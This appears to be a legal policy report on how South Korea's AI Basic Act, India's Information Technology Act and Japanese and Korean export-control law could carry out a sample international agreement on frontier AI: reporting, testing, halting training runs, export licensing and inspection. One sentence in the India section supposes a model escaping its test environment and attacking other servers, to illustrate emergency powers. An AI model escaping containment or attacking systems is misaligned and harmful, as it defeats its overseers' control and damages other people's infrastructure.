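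On 7 August, two of the nine bills were still open for public comment and the other seven were before the Assembly's science and ICT committee. Kim's bill was four days old, so it was presumably one of the two. It does not seem to have reached a committee vote since. An opposition bill cannot pass without Democratic Party support, but parts of Kim's bill could still pass in a merged bill. Committees often merge overlapping bills, as they did with the 19 that became the present Act.

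On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, adopted a framework for future AI laws that may also affect Kim Seong-won's bill. Kim Dong-won's *AI Legislation to Amend Existing Laws First* (2026) reports that, under the framework, ministries should normally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, but should write a separate law for defence and security. The bill follows the general rule by amending the Basic Act, but its purpose is partly national security, so the government could easily accept the idea and move it to the separate law.

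### A law in force with weak penalties

The strongest argument for using the AI Basic Act to carry out a treaty is that South Korea has already done most of the slow work. It has settled which ministry is responsible, who counts as an AI business and how foreign companies receive official demands. The Assembly spent more than four years on these questions, and a government starting from nothing could spend a year on them. South Korea's compute threshold also matches the sample agreement's.

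As in Japan, foreign developers with many local users would probably obey most requests even though the fine is small, but they would be less willing to lose several weeks of training while their competitors kept training.

Some critics think the Act is already too strict. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, warns that the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine its measures to promote the industry. This criticism is hard to accept for the safety duty at present, because the duty applies to very few models, if any, and a company pays a penalty only if it disobeys an order. The criticism is more convincing for high-impact AI. Six months after the Act took effect, businesses were still unhappy with the criteria for deciding which systems count as high-impact, according to Edaily's *Half a Year of the AI Basic Act* (2026).

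The government's attitude may be a bigger obstacle than the wording. After the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected the idea for South Korea. He argued that slowing down is quite different for a leading country than for one still catching up, but said the country needed brakes that work (Park Jong-jin, *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Says 'No' to Slowing AI*, 2026). At the October seminar, the head of the developer Upstage said South Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself, then consider slowing down.

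Those statements are about South Korea acting alone, whereas a treaty would bind its competitors too. A minister could refuse to slow only South Korea's developers and, without contradiction, accept an international power to stop any developer's run. But the government would probably insist that the United States and China join first.

### The five duties under the Act

The government could carry out many of the reporting and testing duties by notice and decree. The other three commitments need an amendment to the AI Basic Act or a different law.

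| Duty | Present Act | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Covered companies submit safety results | A 30-day deadline and a clear duty during training |
| Testing | Covered companies assess and reduce risks | Required tests for cyber and biological harm before release |
| Stopping | The minister can order a company to stop a violation | A power to stop a lawful training run |
| Export licensing | Nothing | Other statutes govern exports |
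| Inspection | Korean officials can enter a company's premises during an investigation | Routine visits, access for foreign inspectors |

A notice could require companies to submit their first results within 30 days of passing the threshold, but it is unclear whether the duties cover a model still in training. Article 32 refers to AI systems, and the decree's condition on advanced technology, as BSA describes it, concerns how a company builds and operates the AI. A developer could argue that nobody operates an unfinished model. BSA has asked the ministry, for other reasons, to apply the duties to models instead of systems, which would help. An amendment that mentions training runs would be safer.

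Testing fits the Act better than the other duties do. Article 32 already requires risk assessment throughout a system's life, and the minister can set the method by notice. The notice could require developers to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons before release, and the AI Safety Institute could design the tests. The requirement would still not cover defence models or models below the threshold.

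Corrective orders have limits as a way to enforce the stopping duty. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the minister may issue "suspension or corrective orders". Such an order must address a violation, however, and training a large model is lawful. Suppose officials discover that a developer in South Korea has started a dangerous training run without assessing its risks. They could order it to stop violating Article 32, but the developer might comply by writing the assessment while training continued. The minister could argue that only a pause would correct the violation, and might win if the danger were serious. But if the developer had already done all its paperwork, there would be no violation to correct.

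The Assembly could fix this with a short amendment that lets the minister halt a run for a limited time, requires quick court review and sets a fine based on turnover. If a bill introduced in February 2027 moved at the pace of the investment Act, it would pass in late May or June. Defence projects would need the same rule in the separate security law, because the sample agreement makes no exception for them.

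Officials can inspect a company's premises only after a complaint or some sign of a violation, so the Act would not support a yearly visit to count chips. The Act also applies to AI businesses, and a company that merely rents out a data centre may not count as one.

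## Carrying AI commitments through India's Information Technology Act and rules

India has no AI Act, so the government would turn first to the Information Technology Act to carry out the sample agreement. The Act became law in June 2000 and gave electronic documents and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. It grew out of a non-binding model law on electronic commerce, cited in its preamble, which the UN General Assembly recommended to all states in January 1997. Ministers can use the Act to make new rules in about four months without a vote in Parliament. But most of its powers concern companies that handle other people's content, and a company that only trains models may not handle any.

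### Four powers and whom they reach

| Power | Whom it reaches | Consequence of disobeying | Does it cover a developer that hosts no user content? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 79: conditions on immunity | Intermediaries | Loss of immunity for users' unlawful content | No |
| Section 69A: blocking orders | Government agencies and intermediaries | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | Only through sites that host its model |
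| Section 70B: directions from the cyber incident agency | Data centres, companies and "any other person" | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both | Yes, on cyber security |
| Section 87: rules | Whoever the Act's other sections cover | Up to 100,000 rupees plus compensation, if no other penalty applies | Only if another section does |

*The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for someone else, or provides a service connected with that record. The definition names search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Under section 79, an intermediary is not liable for its users' content if it takes due care and follows the government's guidelines. An intermediary that ignores the guidelines loses this immunity, and a court can then hold it responsible for what users post.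 This is a serious threat to a social network but not to a laboratory that hosts nothing, because the laboratory has no such immunity in the first place.

Section 79 mainly protects companies that do not select or modify the information they pass on. A chatbot generates its answers, so its provider may never have had immunity for them, although the provider does store users' questions on their behalf, as an intermediary does.

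Section 69A lets the government block public access to information for reasons such as national security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. In June 2020 the government used this power to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. The Act's definition of "information" includes software and databases, so officials could probably order a website to stop Indian users from downloading a dangerous model's weights. They could not use the section to halt a training run, because the public has no access to one.

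Section 70B reaches developers most directly. It lets the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cyber incident agency, demand information from any company and give it directions. CERT-In can use these powers only to carry out its functions, such as forecasting cyber incidents or taking emergency measures against them. The government can add functions by rule, but only if they relate to cyber security, which the Act defines as protecting computers and information from harms such as unauthorised access and disruption.

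The maximum fine under section 70B rose a hundredfold on 30 November 2023, according to *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023), a memorandum from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The new maximum, roughly 100,000 dollars, is about five times South Korea's but less than the 30,000-chip training run costs in two hours. The prison term matters more, because section 85 makes the people in charge of a company guilty of its offence unless they prove they did not know of it or took due care to prevent it. A court can hear the case only if an authorised officer files a complaint.

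Section 87 of the Information Technology Act lets the government make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act". Ministers must lay each rule before Parliament for 30 days while it is in session. The two houses can change or cancel the rule if both agree, but it can apply in the meantime. If a rule sets no penalty of its own, the penalty for breaking it is about 1,000 dollars, plus up to ten times that in compensation to anyone affected.

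These powers all apply only narrowly outside India. Under section 75, the Act covers an offence committed abroad only if it involves a computer located in India, so it would not reach OpenAI training a model in Texas if no computer in India were involved.

### Six hours to report a cyber incident

CERT-In has already imposed a strict reporting duty on almost every company in India without a vote in Parliament. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued on 28 April, gave companies six hours to report a cyber incident after noticing it or hearing about it. The earlier standard was "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours* (2022).

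Companies had some warning. CERT-In said it prepared draft directions and consulted on them in March 2022, according to official answers reprinted in TaxGuru's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*. Mondaq's *An Overview on the CERT-In Cyber Security Directions 2022* (2022) notes that the directions took effect on 27 June, 60 days after issue. That was between 88 and 118 days after the consultation began, depending on its start date in March. CERT-In gave small businesses until 25 September.

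The directions already apply to AI developers. The list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI and machine-learning systems, so a company in Bengaluru that discovered a hacker stealing its model weights would have six hours to tell CERT-In. The South Korean draft notice gives developers 24 hours to report a safety accident. The Indian duty is narrower, though, because it covers only cyber incidents, and a developer would not have to report that its model had explained how to make a biological weapon.

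Another part of the directions could help a government count training runs. Data centres and cloud companies must record who hires their services, for how long and for what purpose, and keep those records for five years. CERT-In could also ask them to record the number of AI chips. Operators may leave India rather than comply. In 2022, several providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and identity, removed their servers from the country to avoid keeping customer records.

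The directions may be legally weak. The law firm Alston & Bird observes that they in effect amended rules the government made in 2013. Ministers must lay rules before Parliament, but section 70B does not require CERT-In to do the same with directions. If CERT-In used a direction to make developers report training runs, a developer could argue that only a rule or an Act can impose that duty.

### A permission requirement that lasted two weeks

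India has come closest to the sample agreement's testing duty with an advisory that MeitY sent to online platforms on 1 March 2024. Under the advisory, as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*, platforms needed the government's "explicit permission" to offer Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or "unreliable". The ministry also asked each platform to report within 15 days on what it had done to comply.

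The advisory followed a complaint about Google's chatbot Gemini, made after a journalist asked it whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to growing official scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the national election that spring.

Platforms had no clear way to comply because the ministry did not define an unreliable model, set a test or say how long a decision on permission would take. A junior minister then announced on social media that start-ups were exempt, although the advisory did not say so. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", as IPRMENTLAW (2024) reports.

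On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that did not require permission. According to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* (2024), the ministry also dropped the compliance report one day before the first reports were due. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the episode as evidence of agility. That is a generous reading, since officials could have learned of the same objections by publishing a draft first.

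The permission requirement was probably unenforceable. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law. The ministry could have threatened a platform's immunity under section 79, but it would have had to persuade a court that an unpublished standard for AI models was part of due care. A developer that sold its model only to other businesses could have ignored the advisory with little risk.

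### Labels on synthetic media

The government used its rule-making power more successfully on deepfakes. MeitY published draft rules on 22 October 2025, took comments and notified the final rules on 10 February 2026. They took effect ten days later, as Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026) reports.

The rules require labels on synthetic content and information about its origin. They also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official or court order, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). In response to consultation, the ministry dropped the draft's requirement that a label cover a tenth of an image.

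These rules apply to AI companies as well as social networks. They cover intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content, according to *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) by DSCI, an Indian data security industry body. A company with a public image generator must therefore label its output or risk losing its immunity. The rules do not cover its training runs.

| Measure | First draft | Issued | In force | Draft to force |
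| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-hour incident reporting | By March 2022 | 28 April 2022 | 27 June 2022 | About three to four months |
| Permission for untested models | None published | 1 March 2024 | Same day, until 15 March | No consultation |
| Synthetic media rules | 22 October 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 121 days |

India can change its rules about as quickly as South Korea can change its AI decree, which takes two to four months. But South Korea would be adjusting a duty that already applies to developers of large models, while India would first have to find a section of the Act that covers those developers.

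### Rules cannot go further than the Act

Indian courts strike down rules that go beyond the Act they were made under. The leading recent example began in April 2023, when the ministry amended its rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that a government fact-checking unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

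In January 2024, Justice Patel voted to strike the rule down and Justice Gokhale voted to uphold it. The government set up the unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. On 20 September a third judge, Justice Chandurkar, sided with Patel, finding that the rule violated the rights to equality, free speech and freedom to carry on a business, that its key words were vague, and that it went beyond the Act. Unless the Supreme Court reverses that decision, it is a strong precedent for anyone challenging an AI rule.

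The ministry based the 2023 amendment on clauses (z) and (zg) of section 87(2), which deal with blocking procedures and guidelines for intermediaries. Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) lists the same two clauses as the basis for the synthetic media rules. Those rules are legally safer because they do not let the government decide which claims about itself are true. But neither clause mentions training, testing or reporting on AI models.

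The fact-checking case is only a partial guide to a rule on computing power, because much of it was about free speech. An earlier ruling is more relevant to AI developers. In August 2021 the Bombay High Court suspended parts of a rule requiring online news publishers to follow a code of ethics, because the Act did not appear to authorise one. Publishers are not intermediaries when they write their own material, and a company training a model could make much the same argument.

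The government wins some of these cases. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by the social network X to a government portal that officials use to send takedown notices under section 79. But that case concerned a platform and its users' posts, which section 79 ordinarily covers.

### From "not needed" to a delayed consultation paper

MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines, published on 5 November 2025, set out the government's official policy that India did not need a separate AI law, given the risks as assessed at the time. A committee led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran drafted them. The guidelines recommended voluntary measures, a database of AI incidents, a coordinating group of officials and a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute. They also acknowledged that the Act's definition of an intermediary might not fit systems that generate content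 themselves, and suggested amending existing laws where gaps appeared.

In March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, presented proposals to replace the whole Act with a Digital India Act that would regulate high-risk AI. The proposals included reconsidering whether every intermediary should have immunity. No bill reached Parliament, and by 2026 officials were discussing a law on AI alone.

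The ministry's position shifted within eight months of the guidelines. On 3 July 2026 S. Krishnan, its top official, said that existing provisions had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He would not give a date, because officials can only prepare a draft.

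On 8 October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its main subject, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October, he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now justified a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports. The paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). New models will keep appearing, so the ministry could give the same reason again next year.

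Parliament is unlikely to act without the government. Bharti Pardhi, a member of the ruling party, introduced a private member's bill on AI ethics in December 2025, but Parliament has not passed one since 1970.

### Whether the old Act is enough

The government's best argument for relying on existing law is its record on deepfakes. It went from a draft to binding rules in four months, changed them in response to comments and soon proposed stricter labels. Parliament could not easily keep amending a statute that quickly. India also has little domestic model training to regulate, since Sarvam's largest known model is probably well below the reporting threshold. Vaishnaw adds that legislation alone cannot govern AI and that technical safeguards are also needed. That is true, but it would be equally true under a new Act.

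Critics object that officials can impose heavy duties on companies without a debate in Parliament. Section 79 also encourages platforms to remove too much, because deleting a lawful post is less risky than keeping an unlawful one and losing immunity. The 2024 advisory supports a further complaint, that companies cannot plan investments if a ministry may announce a permission requirement and abandon it two weeks later.

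Both sides are mostly arguing about content, over which the Act gives the government plenty of power. The more serious problem for the sample agreement is that the Act gives the government too little power over training. Even a minister willing to stretch the Act's meaning would have trouble finding a section that lets anyone ask how many operations a developer has used in training.

### The five duties under the Act

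**Reporting** has the best chance. The government could make a rule giving CERT-In the function of monitoring AI models that might help attackers, and CERT-In could then direct developers and data centres to report large runs. A court might accept this for general-purpose models, which are often good at hacking. But the agreement's threshold also covers models trained only to predict protein structures, for which the duty would be harder to defend. If the process took as long as it did for the 2022 directions, the duty could apply within four months.

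CERT-In could impose part of the **testing** duty in the same way. A developer's model might help someone break into a hospital's computers, so a direction to test for that before release has a plausible link with cyber security, but a direction to test for biological harm does not. The ministry could make biological tests a condition of immunity, but that would affect only companies acting as intermediaries, and a court might well find that section 79 does not cover product design.

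A court would probably strike down a general power to stop training runs, because CERT-In's emergency measures must deal with cyber security incidents, and a large run is not an incident. However, if a model in a Hyderabad data centre escaped its test environment and began attacking other servers, CERT-In could direct the operator to disconnect it at once. That is faster than the 72 hours the agreement allows, but the agreement's duty to stop also applies before anything has gone wrong.

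The Information Technology Act is not needed for **export licensing**, because India controls exports under other statutes.

The Act provides very little support for **inspection**. Section 80 lets police and authorised officials enter a public place, such as a hotel or shop, to search for and arrest suspects, but a private data centre is not a public place. Section 69 lets the government order whoever is in charge of a computer to hand over information stored on it, for reasons including national security. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to seven years. Indian agencies could use such an order to obtain a developer's training logs in a particular case, but the section does not let them bring in foreign inspectors.

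### What a short new Act would have to contain

Online gaming shows how the government might move from rules to a statute. The April 2023 amendment that created the fact-checking duty also provided for industry bodies to regulate online games, but the ministry never approved one. In August 2025 the ministry introduced a bill banning online games played for money. Both houses passed it, and the President signed it on 22 August, two days after its introduction. The treaty statutes described earlier all took much longer.

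An AI Act for the sample agreement could be only a few pages long. It would need to define a developer by what the company trains or offers, whether or not it hosts anyone's content. It could require reports of training runs above 10^26 operations and tests for cyber and biological harm, with the AI Safety Institute setting the standard. It could also let the government update the threshold by notification, as in tax law.

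The power to stop a run needs the most careful drafting. The Act should name the official who may use it, state the danger that justifies it and limit how long an order can last without fresh reasons. It should let a developer challenge an order in court quickly, but keep the order in force until the judge decides, because otherwise a lawsuit would use up the 72 hours. Inspectors would need a right of entry, with penalties for operators who refused.

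Penalties would have to be much larger than they are now. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, 250 times CERT-In's maximum, so a large fine for AI would not be unusual in India. The new Act should also include a clause giving it priority over the Information Technology Act, because section 81 of the older law overrides anything inconsistent with it.

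The commencement date may matter more than any of this. The government published its draft data protection bill on 18 November 2022, and the President signed the Act 266 days later. But the Act's duties depended on rules that the government did not issue until November 2025, and most of the duties were not due to apply until May 2027. If ministers published a draft AI bill on 1 June 2027 and it moved at the same pace, it would become law in late February 2028. Developers would have to start reporting soon afterwards only if Parliament put the threshold, the deadline and a starting date in the AI Act.

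## Export controls in Japan and South Korea as a fast route

Japan and South Korea can already imprison someone for exporting a listed machine without a licence, and their ministers can usually add to the list within two to five months without a legislative vote. Both countries could therefore carry out export licensing sooner than any other duty in the sample agreement. But these laws apply when something leaves the country or passes to a foreigner, so they hardly affect a company that trains and sells a model at home.

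### How the lists change

A control list is the list of goods and technologies that nobody may export without a permit. In Japan it has three layers. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a permit from the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry for certain goods (Article 48) and technology (Article 25), which the Cabinet names in two orders, one for each. The ministry, METI, then sets the exact specifications in an ordinance. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is Japan's Export Trade Control Order?*, stresses that the specification decides whether a product is a listed item, so one machine can be listed while another with the same name is not.

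METI can on its own add an item to Japan's export controls if the Cabinet's order already covers the item's category. In 2024 it added a type of integrated circuit by ordinance, as METI's slides on the amendment show. When Japan added modules containing reprogrammable chips in February 2026, the Cabinet had to amend its order because the modules needed a new entry.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act has a similar structure. Under Article 19, exporters of "strategic items" need the trade minister's permission. A presidential decree sets out the details, and the minister lists the items in a notice. According to the Asian Export Control Seminar's *Export Licensing Procedure in the Republic of Korea* (2020), the government created the system by decree in 1989, but the Act did not clearly provide for it until 1992.

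Japan and South Korea mostly copy their control lists from export control regimes, groups of governments that agree on what to control without signing a treaty. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members and decides by consensus. Its decisions can take a while to reach exporters. According to an outline by Japan's METI, a December 2023 amendment carrying out regime agreements from the previous year took effect in February 2024.

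### Exports that do not pass through customs

A technology transfer means providing know-how, drawings or software, including by email. Japan's Article 25 covers technology for designing, manufacturing or using listed goods. METI can also require a permit to send such technology from Japan to a server abroad.

In Japan, a researcher may need a permit to give controlled technology to a non-resident, even one who works in the same laboratory. Ito's *University Responses to the Revised Rules on 'Deemed Exports'* (2023) explains that a foreign student normally becomes a resident after six months, and the rule then no longer applies. Since May 2022, METI has also covered some residents under strong foreign influence, such as people working under contract to a foreign government.

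South Korea's controls depend on the recipient's nationality instead. A Korean engineer who teaches a foreign colleague in Seoul how to make a listed chip may need permission, however long the colleague has lived there. Hyung (2020), in *The scope of export that requires permission under the Foreign Trade Act*, asks whether permission is also required when the recipient holds both Korean and foreign nationality.

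Catch-all control covers items not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if the buyer or the intended use raises a weapons concern, or if the ministry requires one. Japan widened its system on 9 October 2025. Certain general-purpose goods now need a licence when they may help develop conventional weapons, and METI can demand a licence application even for exports to 27 trusted countries if it suspects the goods will be diverted elsewhere. Catch-all control would let either government stop a shipment of unlisted AI chips to a weapons laboratory. It would not work as a general licence requirement, because most buyers of AI chips raise no such concern.

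### The 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment

Japan's best-known recent change to its list took 114 days in 2023.

- **31 March.** Minister Yasutoshi Nishimura announced that METI would control 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment, and the ministry published a draft ordinance for comment the same day.
- **28 April, day 28.** CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises industry on export controls, submitted its comments. China's semiconductor industry association and two Chinese trade bodies issued objections.
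- **23 May, day 53.** METI issued the ordinance.
- **23 July, day 114.** Exporters had to comply.

The 23 items included 11 kinds of machine for depositing thin films on silicon wafers and four items for lithography, which prints circuit patterns. CISTEC's *Outline of the Draft Ordinance Adding 23 Items of Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) and METI's outline of the final ordinance list the same number of items in each group, so the comments did not shorten the list. A year later, METI adjusted the thresholds for seven items.

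The control covered every destination. Exporters could use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, for 42 countries and regions, but needed a separate permit for each export to about 160 others, including China. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the minister said the control was not a ban and that METI would permit exports as usual if it found no risk of military use.

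### Four days' notice in South Korea

On 20 June 2024, a day after Russia and North Korea signed a defence treaty, South Korea said it would require permission to export 243 more products to Russia and Belarus. The trade ministry announced the revised notice on 5 September, and it took effect four days later, on 9 September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Russia Tightens Export Controls... Military-Use Possible Items Must Obtain Permission*.

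The change brought the total to 1,402 products, including metal-cutting machines and sensors. The law firm Hwawoo puts the 2022 total at 57. The products are not strategic items, so exporters can generally send them elsewhere without a licence. South Korea had in effect used catch-all controls to create a second list for two countries.

| Change | First announcement or draft | In force | Interval |
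| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking equipment, Japan | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 114 days |
| Quantum computers and advanced chip technology, Japan | 26 April 2024 | 8 September 2024 | 135 days |
| Emerging technologies, Japan | 31 January 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 117 days |
| Wider catch-all control, Japan | 31 January 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 251 days |
| 243 products for Russia and Belarus, South Korea | 20 June 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 81 days |

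Sanctions can take effect faster. Japan announced new limits on exports to Russia on 2 October 2026, and a Cabinet order that appears to carry them out took effect 14 days later, according to Hamamoto.

### Whether an AI agreement is a good enough reason

A government needs a legal ground for adding an item to its control list, and an international agreement has not always been enough. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that Japan had unlawfully refused to let exhibitors send certain machines to a trade fair in China. The ministry had followed COCOM, the Western export control group of the Cold War, but the court held that the Act then allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. It awarded no damages. The Diet added international peace and security to the licensing provisions in 1987, after Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

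The government now has considerable freedom under that wording. In 2023 METI said it was acting to "complement" the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it did not need a Wassenaar decision. It could control AI chips on the same ground, even if Japan had not joined an AI treaty.

Article 48(3) also lets the government require approval for exports when necessary to perform a treaty or other international agreement, or to contribute to international efforts for peace. On 19 January 2026 Japan used this power for the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea. Anyone exporting carbon dioxide for storage under a foreign seabed now needs METI's approval. This is a close precedent for an AI treaty because the Cabinet imposed a treaty obligation on private exporters without a new statute.

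The Act also lets METI suspend shipments of chosen goods for up to a month in an emergency, under Article 51. If wider measures are particularly necessary for Japan's own peace and security, the Cabinet can order them under Article 10. It must seek the Diet's approval within 20 days, or promptly at the next session if the Diet is not sitting.

South Korea's Article 19 ties the strategic items list more closely to the regimes. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025) notes that regime decisions are often the stated reason for amending the notice. But the president decides by decree which regimes the article covers, and the decree already includes treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government could add an AI agreement in the same way. Since 2024 the Act has also recognised multilateral cooperation comparable to the regimes.

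Article 11 of the Korean Act is more direct, because it lets the trade minister restrict exports or imports of designated items to carry out duties under a treaty that South Korea has concluded and promulgated. A summit declaration would not qualify, so the minister would have to rely on Article 19. Japan could probably use its security ground to implement a declaration, as long as the items had a plausible military use.

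### AI chips, model weights and rented computing

Hamamoto's account of Japan's goods list, updated in November 2026, mentions no general entry for AI chips. The latest draft, on which METI took comments until 18 November, covers items such as 3D printers for explosive devices and underwater lights. An older entry for powerful computers, taken from the Wassenaar list, measures their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. This is a poor test of AI chips because developers train models mostly with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Negotiators could look instead to the United Kingdom, which added integrated circuits for data centres to its list on 1 December 2026.

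Model weights are harder to fit into Japanese law. The Act defines goods as movable property, so weights sent over the internet would have to count as technology. Article 25(1) covers only technology for designing, making or using listed goods. A model built to design missiles would probably qualify, but it is unclear whether a general-purpose model would, and a company facing prosecution would argue that the Cabinet had gone beyond the Act. South Korea's Act should be easier to use, because its definition of tradable items includes software and other electronic products.

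Both countries also exempt technology that is already public, and Japan exempts transfers made in order to publish technology. A developer that publishes its model weights online could rely on these exemptions. The governments could end them for large models by changing subordinate rules, but licensing would have little effect once people had downloaded the weights. A US rule from early 2025 would have required licences for the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded models with published weights, and the government dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

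A foreign laboratory can also rent chips in Osaka and train a model without any listed item leaving Japan until it downloads the weights. The government could control the rental itself under Article 25(6) of the Japanese Act, which lets it require permits for services to non-residents if leaving them unrestricted would prevent Japan from performing an international agreement. Japanese Law Translation's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949) defines a service as providing "labor or a benefit", which should include rented computing. Article 25(6) would not cover a rental between two residents, and the Act counts a foreign company's Japanese office as a resident.

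South Korea's Act also covers exports of services, but only the kinds named by decree. The English text of the decree on FAOLEX, a UN database of laws, mentions consulting and engineering. The government would probably have to add cloud computing to the decree.

### Penalties and licence conditions

Export control law carries much heavier penalties than either country's AI law. In Japan, someone who exports a listed item without a permit faces up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to 20 million yen. A company can be fined up to 700 million yen, seven times the fine Japan is reportedly considering for AI providers. Either maximum can rise to five times the value of the goods if that is higher, so an illegal shipment of chips worth 30 million dollars could bring a fine of 150 million dollars. METI can also ban the offender from exporting for up to three years, which might hurt a manufacturer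 more than the fine.

The treaty-based powers carry lighter penalties, with up to five years in prison for exporting goods without approval under Article 48(3) and up to three for providing services without a permit under Article 25(6). In South Korea, the general maximum for unlicensed exports of strategic items is five years in prison or a fine of three times their value. Korean officials can also halt transport and revoke permits, according to KLRI's list of the Act's articles.

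Vague entries in the control list are dangerous because the penalties are severe. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested three people from Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of spray dryers, for exporting machines that police said could make biological weapons. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021. The dispute was over whether the machines could be "sterilised" within the meaning of the ordinance. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court found that the police and prosecutors had acted illegally, and METI then rewrote the entry. According to METI's summary of the amendment, the court thought it reasonable to interpret the word in line with the agreement of the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological items. An exact definition of an AI chip in a treaty could similarly help Japanese judges interpret a list based on it.

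Both countries limit how far a ministry could use licence conditions to ask for more than the export itself involves. Article 67 of the Japanese Act allows METI to attach conditions, but only the minimum needed to carry out what the licence covers. South Korea's general administrative law has a similar rule and also requires a condition to be substantially related to the decision.

Requiring a test before export makes most sense for model weights. A ministry deciding whether to allow the export needs to know whether the model can help build a biological weapon, so it could require a test first. The same condition would be hard to justify for chips, because there is no model to test and the exporter does not control what the buyer will train.

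A reporting condition suits chips better. METI could require an exporter to get a written promise from the buyer to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which would help officials check that the buyer uses the chips as stated. But the condition would bind the exporter, not the buyer, so METI could do little to a foreign buyer that broke its promise except refuse the next licence.

Japan also requires companies to tell METI before making certain technology transfers, such as building a factory abroad that will use a sensitive technology. This newer scheme grew out of a 2024 advisory report. On 30 November 2026 METI added eight technologies to the scheme, including light sources for lithography, with effect from 30 January 2027. If METI added frontier model weights, it would learn of planned transfers before having to decide whether they need a licence.

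### A company that stays at home

If SoftBank trained a very large model in Hokkaido and offered it only to Japanese hospitals, it would export nothing, so METI would have no licence to refuse or attach conditions to. Much the same would apply if Naver trained a model near Seoul for Korean customers, although either company would still have to be careful about sharing listed technology with foreign staff.

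Import controls could cover more than export controls. Article 52 of the Japanese Act allows the government to require approval for imports to carry out an international agreement, and Japan buys most of its AI chips from abroad. If the sample agreement required states to track large stocks of chips, METI could perhaps approve imports on condition that the importer report where the chips go and which large training runs use them. South Korea's Article 11 also covers imports. Such conditions would be an aggressive use of trade law. The importer is often a dealer or cloud company that knows little about its customers' training runs, and the conditions would not apply to chips already in the country.

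### How much leverage the equipment gives

The argument for relying on export controls anyway is that very few companies can supply what a modern chip factory needs. The Bangkok Post's *Japan tightens exports of chip gear* (2023) describes Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML as two critical suppliers whose help the United States needed to restrain China's chip industry. Screen, Lasertec and Nikon make other equipment that Japan planned to control. South Korea has a similar advantage in memory. By requiring licences for the high-speed memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make, it could affect most of the world's AI chips, wherever they were designed.

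This gives the two countries considerable influence over governments that refuse to join an AI agreement. Export controls would not stop a training run next month, because withholding equipment reduces the supply of chips only after a delay, and a developer that already has enough chips can keep using them. Hideki Yasuda, an analyst quoted in the same article, expected the controls to force China to develop its own machines. That would weaken the two countries' influence over time.

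China's main legal objection is that Japan's export controls discriminate against it. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade argued in April 2023 that requiring separate permits for exports to China, while allowing bulk licences for 42 other destinations, might breach WTO rules on equal treatment and quantitative restrictions. Japan can invoke the GATT's security exception, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that governments do not have complete freedom to decide when the exception applies. An AI treaty would help Japan show that it was not simply protecting its industry, but WTO members outside the treaty would keep their WTO rights.

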